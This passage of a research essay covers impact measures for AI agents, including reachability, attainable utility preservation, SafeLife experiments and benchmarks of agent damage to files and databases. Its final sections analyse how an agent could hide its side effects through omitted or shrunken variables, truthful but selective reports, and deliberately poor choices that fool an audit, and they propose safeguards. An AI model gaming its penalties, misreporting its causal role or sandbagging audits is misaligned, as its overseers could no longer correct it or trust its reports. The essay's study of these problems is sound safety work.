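where r is the reward for its task and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because it can't earn the reward otherwise, but it will walk around a vase instead of knocking it over to save a little time.

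A simple distance multiplies the change in each variable by a weight and adds up the results:

d = w1|x1 − x1′| + w2|x2 − x2′| + …

If none of these variables describes the vase, breaking it adds nothing to the agent's measured impact. If two of them do, such as "the vase is whole" and "the vase holds water", breaking it counts twice. The weights determine how many moved boxes count as much as one broken vase.

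The choice of baseline matters too. For the file incident, suppose the only variable is whether the file exists.

| Baseline | What the measure compares | Penalty for the agent's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| starting state | the file at 10:00 and the file at the start | 1, but also 1 if the agent does nothing |
| inaction | the file at 10:00 with and without everything the agent did | 0 |
| stepwise inaction | the file just after 09:00 with and without the agent's latest action | 1 |

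If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for what the script deletes as well as for what the agent deletes, so it has a reason to stop the script. Krakovna and colleagues found this kind of interference in a small grid environment where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent took the sushi off the belt under two of the three distance measures they tested.

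The inaction baseline has the same weakness as the but-for test, since the script would have deleted the file anyway. It can also lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another environment, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back so that it would break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

The stepwise baseline avoids both problems but misses delayed effects, such as what later happens to a vase the agent puts on a belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how the two situations would develop if the agent did nothing more, giving later steps less weight. Suppose each step is a minute and counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, and that a permanent difference scores 1. The deletion makes a difference for only five minutes, so its penalty is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. Without the script, the difference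 would be permanent and the penalty would be 1.

That may be reasonable in training, since the deletion deprived people of only five minutes' use of the file. But an agent with a low impact score may still have caused the loss. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a car on a winding road. If doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

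### Billions of chosen features

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed describing the world by millions or even billions of varied features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to measure them. The AI estimates how likely each complete list of values V would be if someone switched it on (X) and if nobody did (¬X). The penalty is the largest difference:

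R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Armstrong and Levinstein expect that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of the features, and that every extra feature makes a loophole harder to find.

However, extra features can also make this penalty smaller. Suppose the AI is certain to destroy a factory that would otherwise be certain to survive. If the factory is the only feature, R is 1. Adding the results of ten coin tosses that the AI doesn't affect lowers R to 1/1,024, because each complete list of values then has a probability of at most 1/1,024. The AI still does the same damage. Adding up the differences over all the lists and halving the total would give 1 in both cases. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could work.

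Designers also have to decide which features to leave out. For example, they can't include the AI's own electricity consumption, because just switching the AI on would change it. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that the AI calculates the penalty itself, so a change in how it pre-processes its inputs might change what the penalty measures.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid lists of predefined features, which take a lot of human work and are unlikely to scale to complex environments. Their measure, relative reachability, asks how many states the agent can no longer reach:

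d = average over all states s of max(reach(s′, s) − reach(s(t), s), 0)

Here reach(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. Another version assigns lower values to states that take longer to reach.

Relative reachability was designed to fix a problem with a simpler measure that checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. The simpler measure gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In a test where the agent had to move a box out of its way, the agent using the simpler measure pushed the box into a corner, whichever baseline was used. With relative reachability, it took a longer route that kept the box movable.

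The measure still depends on how someone has divided the world into states. Suppose the state records only whether each vase is whole, and every combination of whole and broken vases is reachable at first. Breaking one vase rules out half the states, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking ten gives 0.999. Breaking a hundred gives almost exactly 1, which is barely more than the penalty for ten.

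The penalty also depends on how many values a variable can take. If the state distinguishes nine ways for a vase to be broken, breaking the vase rules out nine of its ten possible conditions, and the penalty for the same break rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is impractical beyond small grids because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. Their method also needs a simulator to work out the baseline. They suggest using a set of representative states and learning from human feedback which states matter more. Either change would bring back some of the choices the measure was supposed to avoid.

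### Effects missing from the agent's state

A self-driving car that speeds through a puddle may splash pedestrians. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, use this example to show how an agent can do its task well according to its own model and still do harm. They note that an agent's state may contain only the features relevant to its task, while reachability measures assume that the state contains enough information to calculate the deviation from a baseline. If the car's state doesn't record whether pedestrians are wet, any measure of distance between states will give 0 for two outcomes that differ only in that respect.

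Human feedback can sometimes help an agent avoid damage even when its state has no variable for that damage. If people object whenever the car drives fast through a puddle, the car needs to detect only the puddle and its own speed. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method that learns a penalty from such feedback, then minimizes side effects without letting task performance fall by more than a fixed amount.

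Another method locks every feature that people might not want changed. If the agent can't complete its task with them locked, it asks a person which ones it may alter. This makes the choice explicit, but the agent can ask only about features it already represents. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that feedback is expensive and may be late or biased. They also say that finding representations that let people understand the agent's questions is largely an open problem.

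### A learned penalty in SafeLife

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of features with a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be arbitrary. It penalises an action for changing how much of each reward the agent could earn in future:

penalty = (λ/n) · sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no action)|

Here n is the number of auxiliary rewards, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of kind i the agent could expect after taking action a in state s. Early tests used random rewards in tiny grids. In 2020, researchers tried a learned variable in a much larger environment.

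*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced that environment, SafeLife, which is based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. Disturbing fragile green patterns nearby does not change its reward, but the benchmark counts this as a side effect.

The score uses variables that people chose. It compares the positions of green cells with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing, averaged over 1,000 later states because some levels are random. Shifting a cell by one square adds about 0.2, shifting it by five adds about 0.76, and destroying it adds 1. Wainwright and Eckersley say developers should use this score only for testing. An agent trained on it could learn to protect green cells without learning to avoid side effects in general.

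Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained their agent in three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used the resulting images, reduced in size and converted to brightness values, to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Its latent state was a single number.
2. That number became the only auxiliary reward. For a million steps, a network learned how much of it the agent could earn from each state and action.
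3. The agent then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing that amount. The researchers raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares the result with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| build patterns, simple levels | 28% | higher |
| remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
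| build patterns, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| build patterns, with random new cells appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

Turner and colleagues also tested a penalty in specified variables, based on how many cells differed from the start of the level. With this penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects than with the learned penalty when removing patterns and when building near many green cells, but it earned less reward. On levels where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned none. The specified penalty used the starting state as its baseline, so it also counted changes the agent hadn't made, and the failure on those levels therefore doesn't show that specified variables are worse.

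The learned penalty also had failures of its own:

- More latents usually meant more side effects, although 16 latents did well when every episode used a new level.
- Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one gave poor results, which surprised the researchers because extra rewards had helped in earlier tests.
- When the researchers raised the final λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving entirely.
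- Replacing the encoder with a random projection of the image gave little benefit on three tasks, though on the fourth it removed 48% of side effects.

The random projection's success on one task suggests that an auxiliary variable may not need to represent anything in particular. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns reduces the agent's ability to earn many different rewards, so a single reward is often enough to detect the destruction. But they couldn't explain why one latent worked so well. Each run took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 without the penalty.

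### A box and a vase

SafeLife doesn't show how a learned measure weighs one kind of damage against another. Suppose an agent moves one box and breaks one vase, and the measure adds up the changes. In variables specified by humans, each change counts as 1. But training may not determine the scale of each learned variable, so the agent's encoder could shrink the vase variable until a break changes it by only 0.05.

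| Variables | Box moved | Vase broken | Total | Vase's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chosen by people | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| learned by the encoder | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 4.8% |

The total falls by almost half, but the change in the relative penalties matters more. An agent trained on the learned measure would choose to break 19 vases, for a penalty of 0.95, over moving one box. Increasing β doesn't help, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

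Dividing everything by one overall scale doesn't help either. It corrects for an encoder that shrinks all its coordinates equally, but it leaves the vase's share at 4.8%. The original AUP penalty included this division because the units of an auxiliary reward are arbitrary, as Overman and Bayati (2026) explain in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which extends the penalty to other kinds of scores for language-model agents.

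Rotating the variables can completely hide the broken vase from a measure of impact. Under the same 45-degree rotation that mixed the positions of the cup and the knife, the absolute changes in the learned coordinates add up to 1.41 whether the agent only moves the box or also breaks the vase. Once the agent has moved the box, breaking the vase adds nothing to the measured impact. Straight-line distance avoids this problem because rotation preserves it, but it doesn't correct for the shrunken coordinate.

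### Work since SafeLife

The SafeLife results are now dated and come from a game and small networks trained for one task at a time. The 2023 review *Low impact agency* still found unsolved problems even in defining low impact.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested a penalty based on random auxiliary rewards, again in small grids. Their agent could reach its goal faster by smashing large water vats. In the simplest level, about 4% of the vats survived without the penalty and 99.5% with it. In another level, a person was trapped in a vat. Without the penalty, the agent smashed the vat as a shortcut, freeing the person in 98.7% of episodes. The rate fell to 0.3% with the penalty, then rose to 99.8% when the researchers added a separate reward for taking the trapped person's situation into account.

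AUP is also limited because it measures what the agent itself could still achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and a later method based on future tasks both protect the agent's own options. An agent that deletes a stranger's photographs may lose no option that its auxiliary rewards measure.

### Side effects of agents that use tools

AI agents now cause side effects outside games. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files. Harmful writes, such as overwriting source code with placeholders, made up 44% of these, deletions 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

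Several benchmarks from 2026 score such side effects directly from records of what changed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. Any other change the agent made counted as collateral damage, apart from a few bookkeeping exceptions.

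Agents did such damage in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. Agents broke the rules most often when requests were ambiguous, in 38.8% of those tasks. For example, many models that were asked to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" chose one of two matching emails instead of asking which one the user meant.

This measure needs no counterfactual. If nobody had authorised the agent to delete the file at 09:00, the deletion would count even though the script was about to do the same. But the measure doesn't capture how bad a change is, and somebody has to decide what the user authorised. Three annotators who hadn't written the benchmark agreed with it on 72 of the 78 changes for which they reached a clear majority, and they were divided on others. If only changes visible to outsiders count, the overall rate halves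 to 7.6%.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of tasks in which an agent changed something outside its goal. Its model did so in 10% to 12% of tasks before fine-tuning and in 0% of new tasks of the same kind afterwards.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) compared entire databases before and after each of 2,128 runs by nine models. One task involved a change that needed a board's approval. Three of the models did damage in 20 runs of this task, and the original benchmark's checker scored 18 of these runs as successes because it read only the columns that the goal mentioned, and the agents had damaged other columns. This is the puddle problem again, except that here the database recorded the damage and the checker didn't read it.

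Comparing whole databases still requires human judgement. Khurdi excluded columns that always change, such as timestamps, and specified for each task which changes counted as damage. Severity depended on the most serious single change, so a run in which an agent wrongly reassigned 189 support cases still scored "low". A measure that also counted changes would need what Khurdi calls a defensible exchange rate between breadth and kind. The weights for boxes and vases raise the same difficulty. Some damage may also remain after every column is back to normal. If an agent bypasses an approval and somebody then resets the record, the database looks the same as before, but nobody gave the approval.

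*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) covers more of the system, including access rights, settings and how long the database keeps its data. Its main measure counts planted records that an agent destroyed or altered without good reason and that the database's own recovery tools couldn't restore. Before the experiment, the researchers damaged every type of database they used to make sure that the comparison would detect the damage. They also planned to measure leaks of protected data but didn't implement that part. Leaks need a separate check because copying a password leaves the original in place.

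### Coverage, cost, errors and accountability

| Approach | Coverage | Cost | Typical error | Who answers for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a list of chosen features | whatever the designers thought of | people's time, for every new setting | an omitted feature | whoever wrote the list |
| changes outside an authorised set | every recorded change the agent makes | a list of permissions for each task | a wrong or disputed permission | whoever set the permissions |
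| a comparison of whole databases | every stored value, anticipated or not | access to the system before and after | damage that leaves no trace in the data | whoever chose the exclusions and severities |
| learned latents | possibly effects that nobody listed | training, plus tests of what the latents represent | a shrunken, mixed or missing coordinate | whoever chose the encoder and its data, though nobody chose each latent |

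Files and databases already store their state in variables that somebody defined before the incident. Comparing that state before and after the agent acted can reveal changes that nobody predicted. For judging what an agent did there, this seems better than using learned variables, which had the strongest case when the alternative was to list every possible side effect by hand. A household robot has no such record of the room, so it needs a learned representation more.

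Preventing damage is harder than measuring it afterwards, because the agent has to predict the new state before it acts. *EnvSimBench* (2026) found that language models simulating the results of actions systematically neglected the main action's side effects. When an action should have changed five or more fields, many models predicted no change at all. An impact measure that relied on such a prediction would score some of the actions with the most side effects at zero, even if people had chosen every variable well.

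Errors in a specified measure are also easier to dispute. A customer can object that the list omits backups or that reassigning 189 cases isn't minor. Before the customer can sensibly object to a learned measure's weight of 0.05 on a latent, someone has to show that the latent represents vases.

### Combining human and learned variables

In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained their agent with a learned variable and then judged it by what happened to the green cells, which the training never singled out. This specified score can reveal a failure of the learned variable, but only for the kinds of damage it includes.

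Developers can also use human variables to correct the learned weights. If they break a vase in a sandbox and the coordinate changes by 0.05, they can multiply that coordinate by 20, which brings the total for the box and the vase back to 2. But this also multiplies any noise, so a random error of 0.02 in the coordinate becomes 0.4, nearly half the change measured for a broken vase.

Training can link latent variables to human-described outcomes from the start. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes an optional training term that rewards a world model for predicting the outcome of an intervention from its latent state. If "the vase is broken" is one of those outcomes, the term encourages the model to keep information about the vase. It doesn't determine how much the latent state changes when the vase breaks, since a predictor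 can read a coordinate that changes by 0.05 as easily as one that changes by 1. A penalty based on the predicted outcomes would therefore be safer than one based on distances between latent states.

Another option is to use each kind of variable for the task it suits. A comparison of whole databases, or a learned model where no database exists, can flag anything unusual, and people can then decide which changes matter and by how much. The weights for common kinds of damage, like the variables themselves, are better chosen before anything goes wrong.

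Developers can test any design by causing damage themselves, as the database researchers did. For the robot, they could move a box, break a vase, do both, and break ten vases, then check that the score rises by roughly the intended amount each time. They should repeat the test after retraining the encoder, because the new latents may have different scales.

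## When training or choice gives an agent a model that hides its effects

If a developer breaks a vase in a sandbox and the impact score barely changes, the agent's model may leave out the damage by accident. But training may also have favoured such a model, because an agent gets a better score when its damage barely registers. A capable agent might even choose such a model itself.

Stated exactly, the worry is that an agent's action changes something people care about, but counts as changing little or nothing in the model that somebody uses to penalise the agent, judge it or report on it. This could happen in three ways:

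- **Omission.** The task doesn't need the variable, so the agent's model never includes it.
- **Shrinking.** Developers train the encoder together with a penalty on changes in the latent state, and training lowers the penalty by shrinking the vase's coordinate.
- **Selective description.** The agent can represent the damage, but it uses or reports a description in which the damage doesn't count.

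To tell these apart, a developer can train a small network to read the vase's condition from the agent's latent state. If the network can't, the model has probably omitted the vase. If it can, but breaking the vase hardly changes the impact score, the vase's coordinate is too small. In selective description, the agent's report leaves out the vase, though the agent may act on the information, for instance by steering around the broken pieces.

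### Variables the task doesn't need

Omission has the most evidence behind it, partly because designers often aim for it. In their work on specialist representations, Zheng and colleagues want models to keep only what a task requires, for efficiency and robustness. A self-driving car, for example, has to plan around the positions and velocities of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, but not around billboards. If a car with such a model sprayed a billboard with mud, no variable in the model would represent the change.

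Omission also seems to happen unintentionally, as when the language models in EnvSimBench overlooked side effects. But these oversights don't show a bias in the agent's favour, and a missing variable can also make an agent look worse. For example, in a model of the file incident that leaves out the scheduled script, the file would have survived without the agent.

An agent can also change its own training data without representing that it does so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. The paper considers a system that recommends content and is judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It could improve by learning what users like, or by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. If its model has no variable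 for its influence on users, a change in their tastes will appear to have happened by itself.

In the paper, "hidden" describes the incentive, not the effect. An incentive is hidden if the system behaves as if the incentive were absent, and a change to the learning algorithm or training set-up can make the system act on it. A system that has never exploited its influence on users may therefore start to do so after an apparently harmless update.

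### A shortcut and a shrinking variable

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that earns 10 but breaks a vase, with a penalty of 5, or a detour that earns 6 and breaks nothing. If people have fixed the variables used to compute the penalty, the detour scores higher, 6 to 5. Now suppose the penalty instead depends on how far the latent state moves, and the encoder multiplies the vase's coordinate by c. The shortcut then scores 10 − 5c.

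| c | Penalty for the vase | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 9.75 | 6 |

The shortcut wins once c is below 0.8, although it breaks the vase in every row.

Whether training gets that far depends on what the agent does early on. Let p be the share of runs in which it takes the shortcut. Its average score is

p(10 − 5c) + (1 − p)6 = 6 + p(4 − 5c)

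Increasing p changes this score at a rate of 4 − 5c. When c is 1 the rate is −1, so training makes the shortcut rarer. Increasing c changes the score at a rate of −5p, so training also lowers c for as long as the agent sometimes takes the shortcut. If c falls below 0.8 before p reaches 0, training starts making the shortcut more common.

Suppose training starts at c = 1 and changes p and c in small steps proportional to these rates. The tipping point is then a starting value of p = 0.2. An agent that starts by taking the shortcut in 10% of runs gives it up while c is still about 0.97. An agent that starts at 30% cuts back to about 22%, but by then c has fallen to 0.8, and the agent begins taking the shortcut more and more often. An untrained agent that picks a route at random starts at 50%, well above the tipping point.

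A larger penalty helps in this simple model. With a penalty of k, the tipping point is 1 − 4/k, so doubling the penalty from 5 to 10 raises it from 0.2 to 0.6. Slowing the encoder's learning to a quarter of its speed also helps, raising the tipping point for the original penalty to 0.4.

### How the penalty reaches the encoder

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learning algorithm receives the reward as a finished number. It can change what the agent does, but it has no direct way to lower the penalty by adjusting the encoder that produced it. Several design choices remove this protection:

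- Developers add the penalty to a single training objective and update the encoder along with everything else.
- They improve the agent's actions by tracing the predicted score back through its world model, and let the same step update the world model.
- They train several encoders and keep the one with the best penalised score. This favours a small c even if no single training run does.
- They keep retraining the encoder on the agent's own records. If the agent has already broken every vase within reach, the new records contain no breakages, and the encoder has little reason to represent them.

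The encoder must also help the world model predict observations, but this may not protect the vase. Kori and Russo point out that rescaling latent variables can leave the learned mechanisms unchanged. Predictions become less accurate only when the coordinate is so small that noise obscures it.

A requirement on how widely the latent states spread, like LeJEPA's, resists shrinking. A penalty on latent change encourages it, because the penalty rewards the encoder for making the latent state after the agent's action similar to the baseline. Adding such a penalty to LeJEPA also changes the training objective, so Klindt and colleagues' theorem about the best encoders no longer applies.

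Shrinking can be advantageous, but none of this shows that it has happened. The SafeLife experiments couldn't have revealed shrinking, because Turner and colleagues trained their encoder before introducing the penalty. Direct experimental evidence seems to be missing, but researchers could get some from a small experiment in which they train the robot with and without a link from the penalty to the encoder and compare the values of c.

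### Choosing a favourable description

Suppose a company asks its agent whether it caused the loss of the file. The agent answers that the file would have been gone at 10:00 whatever the agent had done. This is true, and it amounts to using the model with only A and D, in which the deletion is not a cause. Anyone who checks the answer against the logs will find no false statement, so they have to notice that the answer leaves out which program deleted the file.

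Chance gives an agent more room to choose. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that knowing how likely each outcome is after each action doesn't, in general, settle what would have happened otherwise in a particular case. Suppose that a vase breaks half the time on either of two routes. Two models fit:

- The vases that break on one route would also have broken on the other, so the robot's choice never matters.
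- The vases that break on one route would have survived on the other, so the robot's choice always matters.

Both models predict a 50% chance of breakage on each route, so an agent could plan equally well with either and report the one that clears it of causing the breakage.

This route has been argued for but not yet tested in experiments. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) proposes learning what agents believe about causes, such as which parts of their environment they consider safe to manipulate, but it is a research plan without results. A direct test would give agents the same incident with and without a penalty for causing harm, and check whether they leave out more relevant variables when the penalty applies.

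### Do capable agents have to model their effects?

The main argument against the worry is that an agent must know what its actions do to be good at changing the world. Zhu notes that we can view even a policy as containing an implicit model of the world, and several theorems make this idea precise.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If its decisions are always optimal, the model is exact for almost all environments. The proof reconstructs the model from the points at which the agent's decision changes.

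In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) describe an agent that has to guess whether a variable A is 0 or 1. When another variable, B, is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7. The agent is told that someone will set B to 0 with probability q, and will otherwise set A to 1. Guessing 0 is then right with probability 0.7q, and guessing 1 is right with probability 1 − 0.7q, so the best guess changes from 1 to 0 as q rises past 5/7. An observer who sees the agent switch there can work out the 0.7 without seeing A or B, so the agent's policy must contain that information.

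Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that pursue goals with many steps. Suppose a robot can bump a shelf 100 times, and somebody replaces the vase whenever it falls. The robot has to commit in advance either to "the vase falls at most k times" or to "it falls more than k times". If each bump knocks the vase down with probability 0.3, a competent robot switches from the second goal to the first when k is about 30, so an observer can infer the probability from the value of k at which the robot switches.

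Their theorem bounds the error in any recovered probability P by

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ is how far its success rate can fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. The error shrinks as agents become able to pursue longer goals. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

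This is a good reason to doubt that a capable agent could stay unaware of effects that matter to its goals. For example, a robot that often has to fetch water in vases will learn what breaks them.

### Side effects that escape the theorems

The theorems tell us much less about effects that don't matter to the agent's goals. Richens and Everitt's result covers only variables that influence the agent's score. If the penalty is based on a separate sensor that measures the vase's condition, the vase influences the score, and the theorem's reasoning suggests that a robust agent has to model it. If the penalty is based on a latent coordinate instead, the agent needs to predict that coordinate, which may have little to do with the vase.

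Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect its score through the environment. This is true of a system that labels images but not of a robot that moves things. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent's effects on its environment, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to them. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version for agents whose actions affect their environment.

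The algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper requires as input which variables the decision affects directly, and how. In their example, an AI system controls a lawn sprinkler. The algorithm can recover how the month affects rain, but its input must include how the sprinkler and the rain affect the wetness of the grass. It also leaves out any variable that doesn't influence the score, such as whether a neighbour's cellar floods.

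Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state, that the environment's rules don't change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption fails if the agent can break a vase that nobody can mend or replace, or delete a file that has no backup. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover environments with irreversible damage, which is often the damage people most want an impact measure to detect.

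A model can also miss rare damage. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an event with a probability of 0.5, and at most about 0.015 for one with a probability of 0.01. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions with a model in which the rarer event never happens. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

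*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. But the goals in the proof refer to the true state. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent may not need to know how the world really works. For example, an agent that has to make a directory listing look tidy doesn't need to learn what happens to backups that the listing doesn't show.

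Nayebi requires good performance only on average and proves that some agents must remember certain differences between past events. The minimum score an agent loses by not remembering a difference depends on how often its goals test that difference. Suppose an agent's memory is the same whether or not it has broken a vase, and 1% of its tests would come out one way at least 90% of the time if the vase were broken and the other way at least 90% of the time if it were whole. The agent must then lose at least about 0.44% of the best achievable score, so an agent that falls 1% short on average could still have no memory of breaking the vase. If no test depends on the vase, the minimum loss is zero. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* addresses the related question of what an agent must remember when it has to work out its situation from its own history.

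Nayebi also proves that, under further conditions, two good agents that store nothing unnecessary have equivalent memories. Memories count as equivalent if a reversible recoding turns one into the other. Multiplying a coordinate by 0.05 is reversible, so the theorem does not rule out shrinking it.

Richens and colleagues stress that even where their theorems apply, they show that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. The policy could contain everything about the vase while a separate encoder calculates the penalty without that information.

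### Safeguards and who controls the variables

The safeguards share the principle that whoever benefits from a low score, whether the agent or its developer, shouldn't control the variables that produce it.

| Safeguard | Against omission | Against shrinking | Against selective description |
|---|---|---|---|
| a frozen or separately trained encoder | no help | blocks the penalty's influence during training | no help |
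| audit variables fixed in advance | works for listed damage | works for listed damage | works for listed damage |
| outside measurement | works for recorded damage | works for recorded damage | shows what changed, but not who caused it |
| comparison across several models | works if some models had other data or tasks | works if some models had no penalty | works if someone else chose some of the variables |

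**Freezing the encoder** stops it from shrinking a variable any further, but the agent can still look for situations in which the variable is already small. Suppose the encoder gives the vase its full weight in daylight but only half in dim light. A robot that waits until dusk scores 7.5 for the shortcut, which is better than the detour. Freezing also doesn't help if the encoder never represented the vase, and a frozen encoder may miss new kinds of objects. If developers then replace it with whichever new encoder gives the best penalised score, they again favour encoders that shrink variables.

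Audit variables avoid this if someone defines them before training and the agent can't change them. For the robot, one could be a sensor reading that shows whether the vase is whole. Developers can use such a variable in the penalty or reserve it for testing, but they can't fully do both, because a variable used in training no longer provides an independent test. Repeatedly adjusting an agent until it passes the audit also makes the test less independent, even if the audit is never part of the training objective.

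Outside measurement relies on records that the agent can't edit, such as a customer's own copy of a database. Determining which of the recorded changes the agent caused still requires a causal model. Outside measurement can also mislead if the agent influences the people doing the measuring. For example, if damage is measured by complaints, an agent that persuades customers not to complain will seem to do less damage, which is another case of auto-induced distributional shift.

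**Comparing models** can expose shrinking directly. Developers can train some copies of the encoder with the penalty and some without, then break a vase and measure how far each copy's latent state moves. Because scales can differ arbitrarily between training runs, they should divide that distance by how far the state moves after a change the agent can't influence, such as nightfall. If the ratio is consistently lower in the copies trained with the penalty, the penalty is the likely reason.

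An investigator can also compare what an agent reports with what its choices reveal. Richens and colleagues' procedure needs only the agent's policy, not its internal activations. They show that if the agent acts competently by the standards of its own model, rather than those of the real world, the procedure recovers that model. If the agent's choices imply that it expects the shortcut to break the vase, but it reports that nothing will change, the investigator has evidence of selective description. But the procedure relies on the agent choosing well, so an agent could disguise its model by deliberately choosing badly during the test.

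Agreement between models means little if they share data, task and penalty, as copies trained from different random seeds do. A better check is a model that someone else built from other records without knowing how the agent would score.
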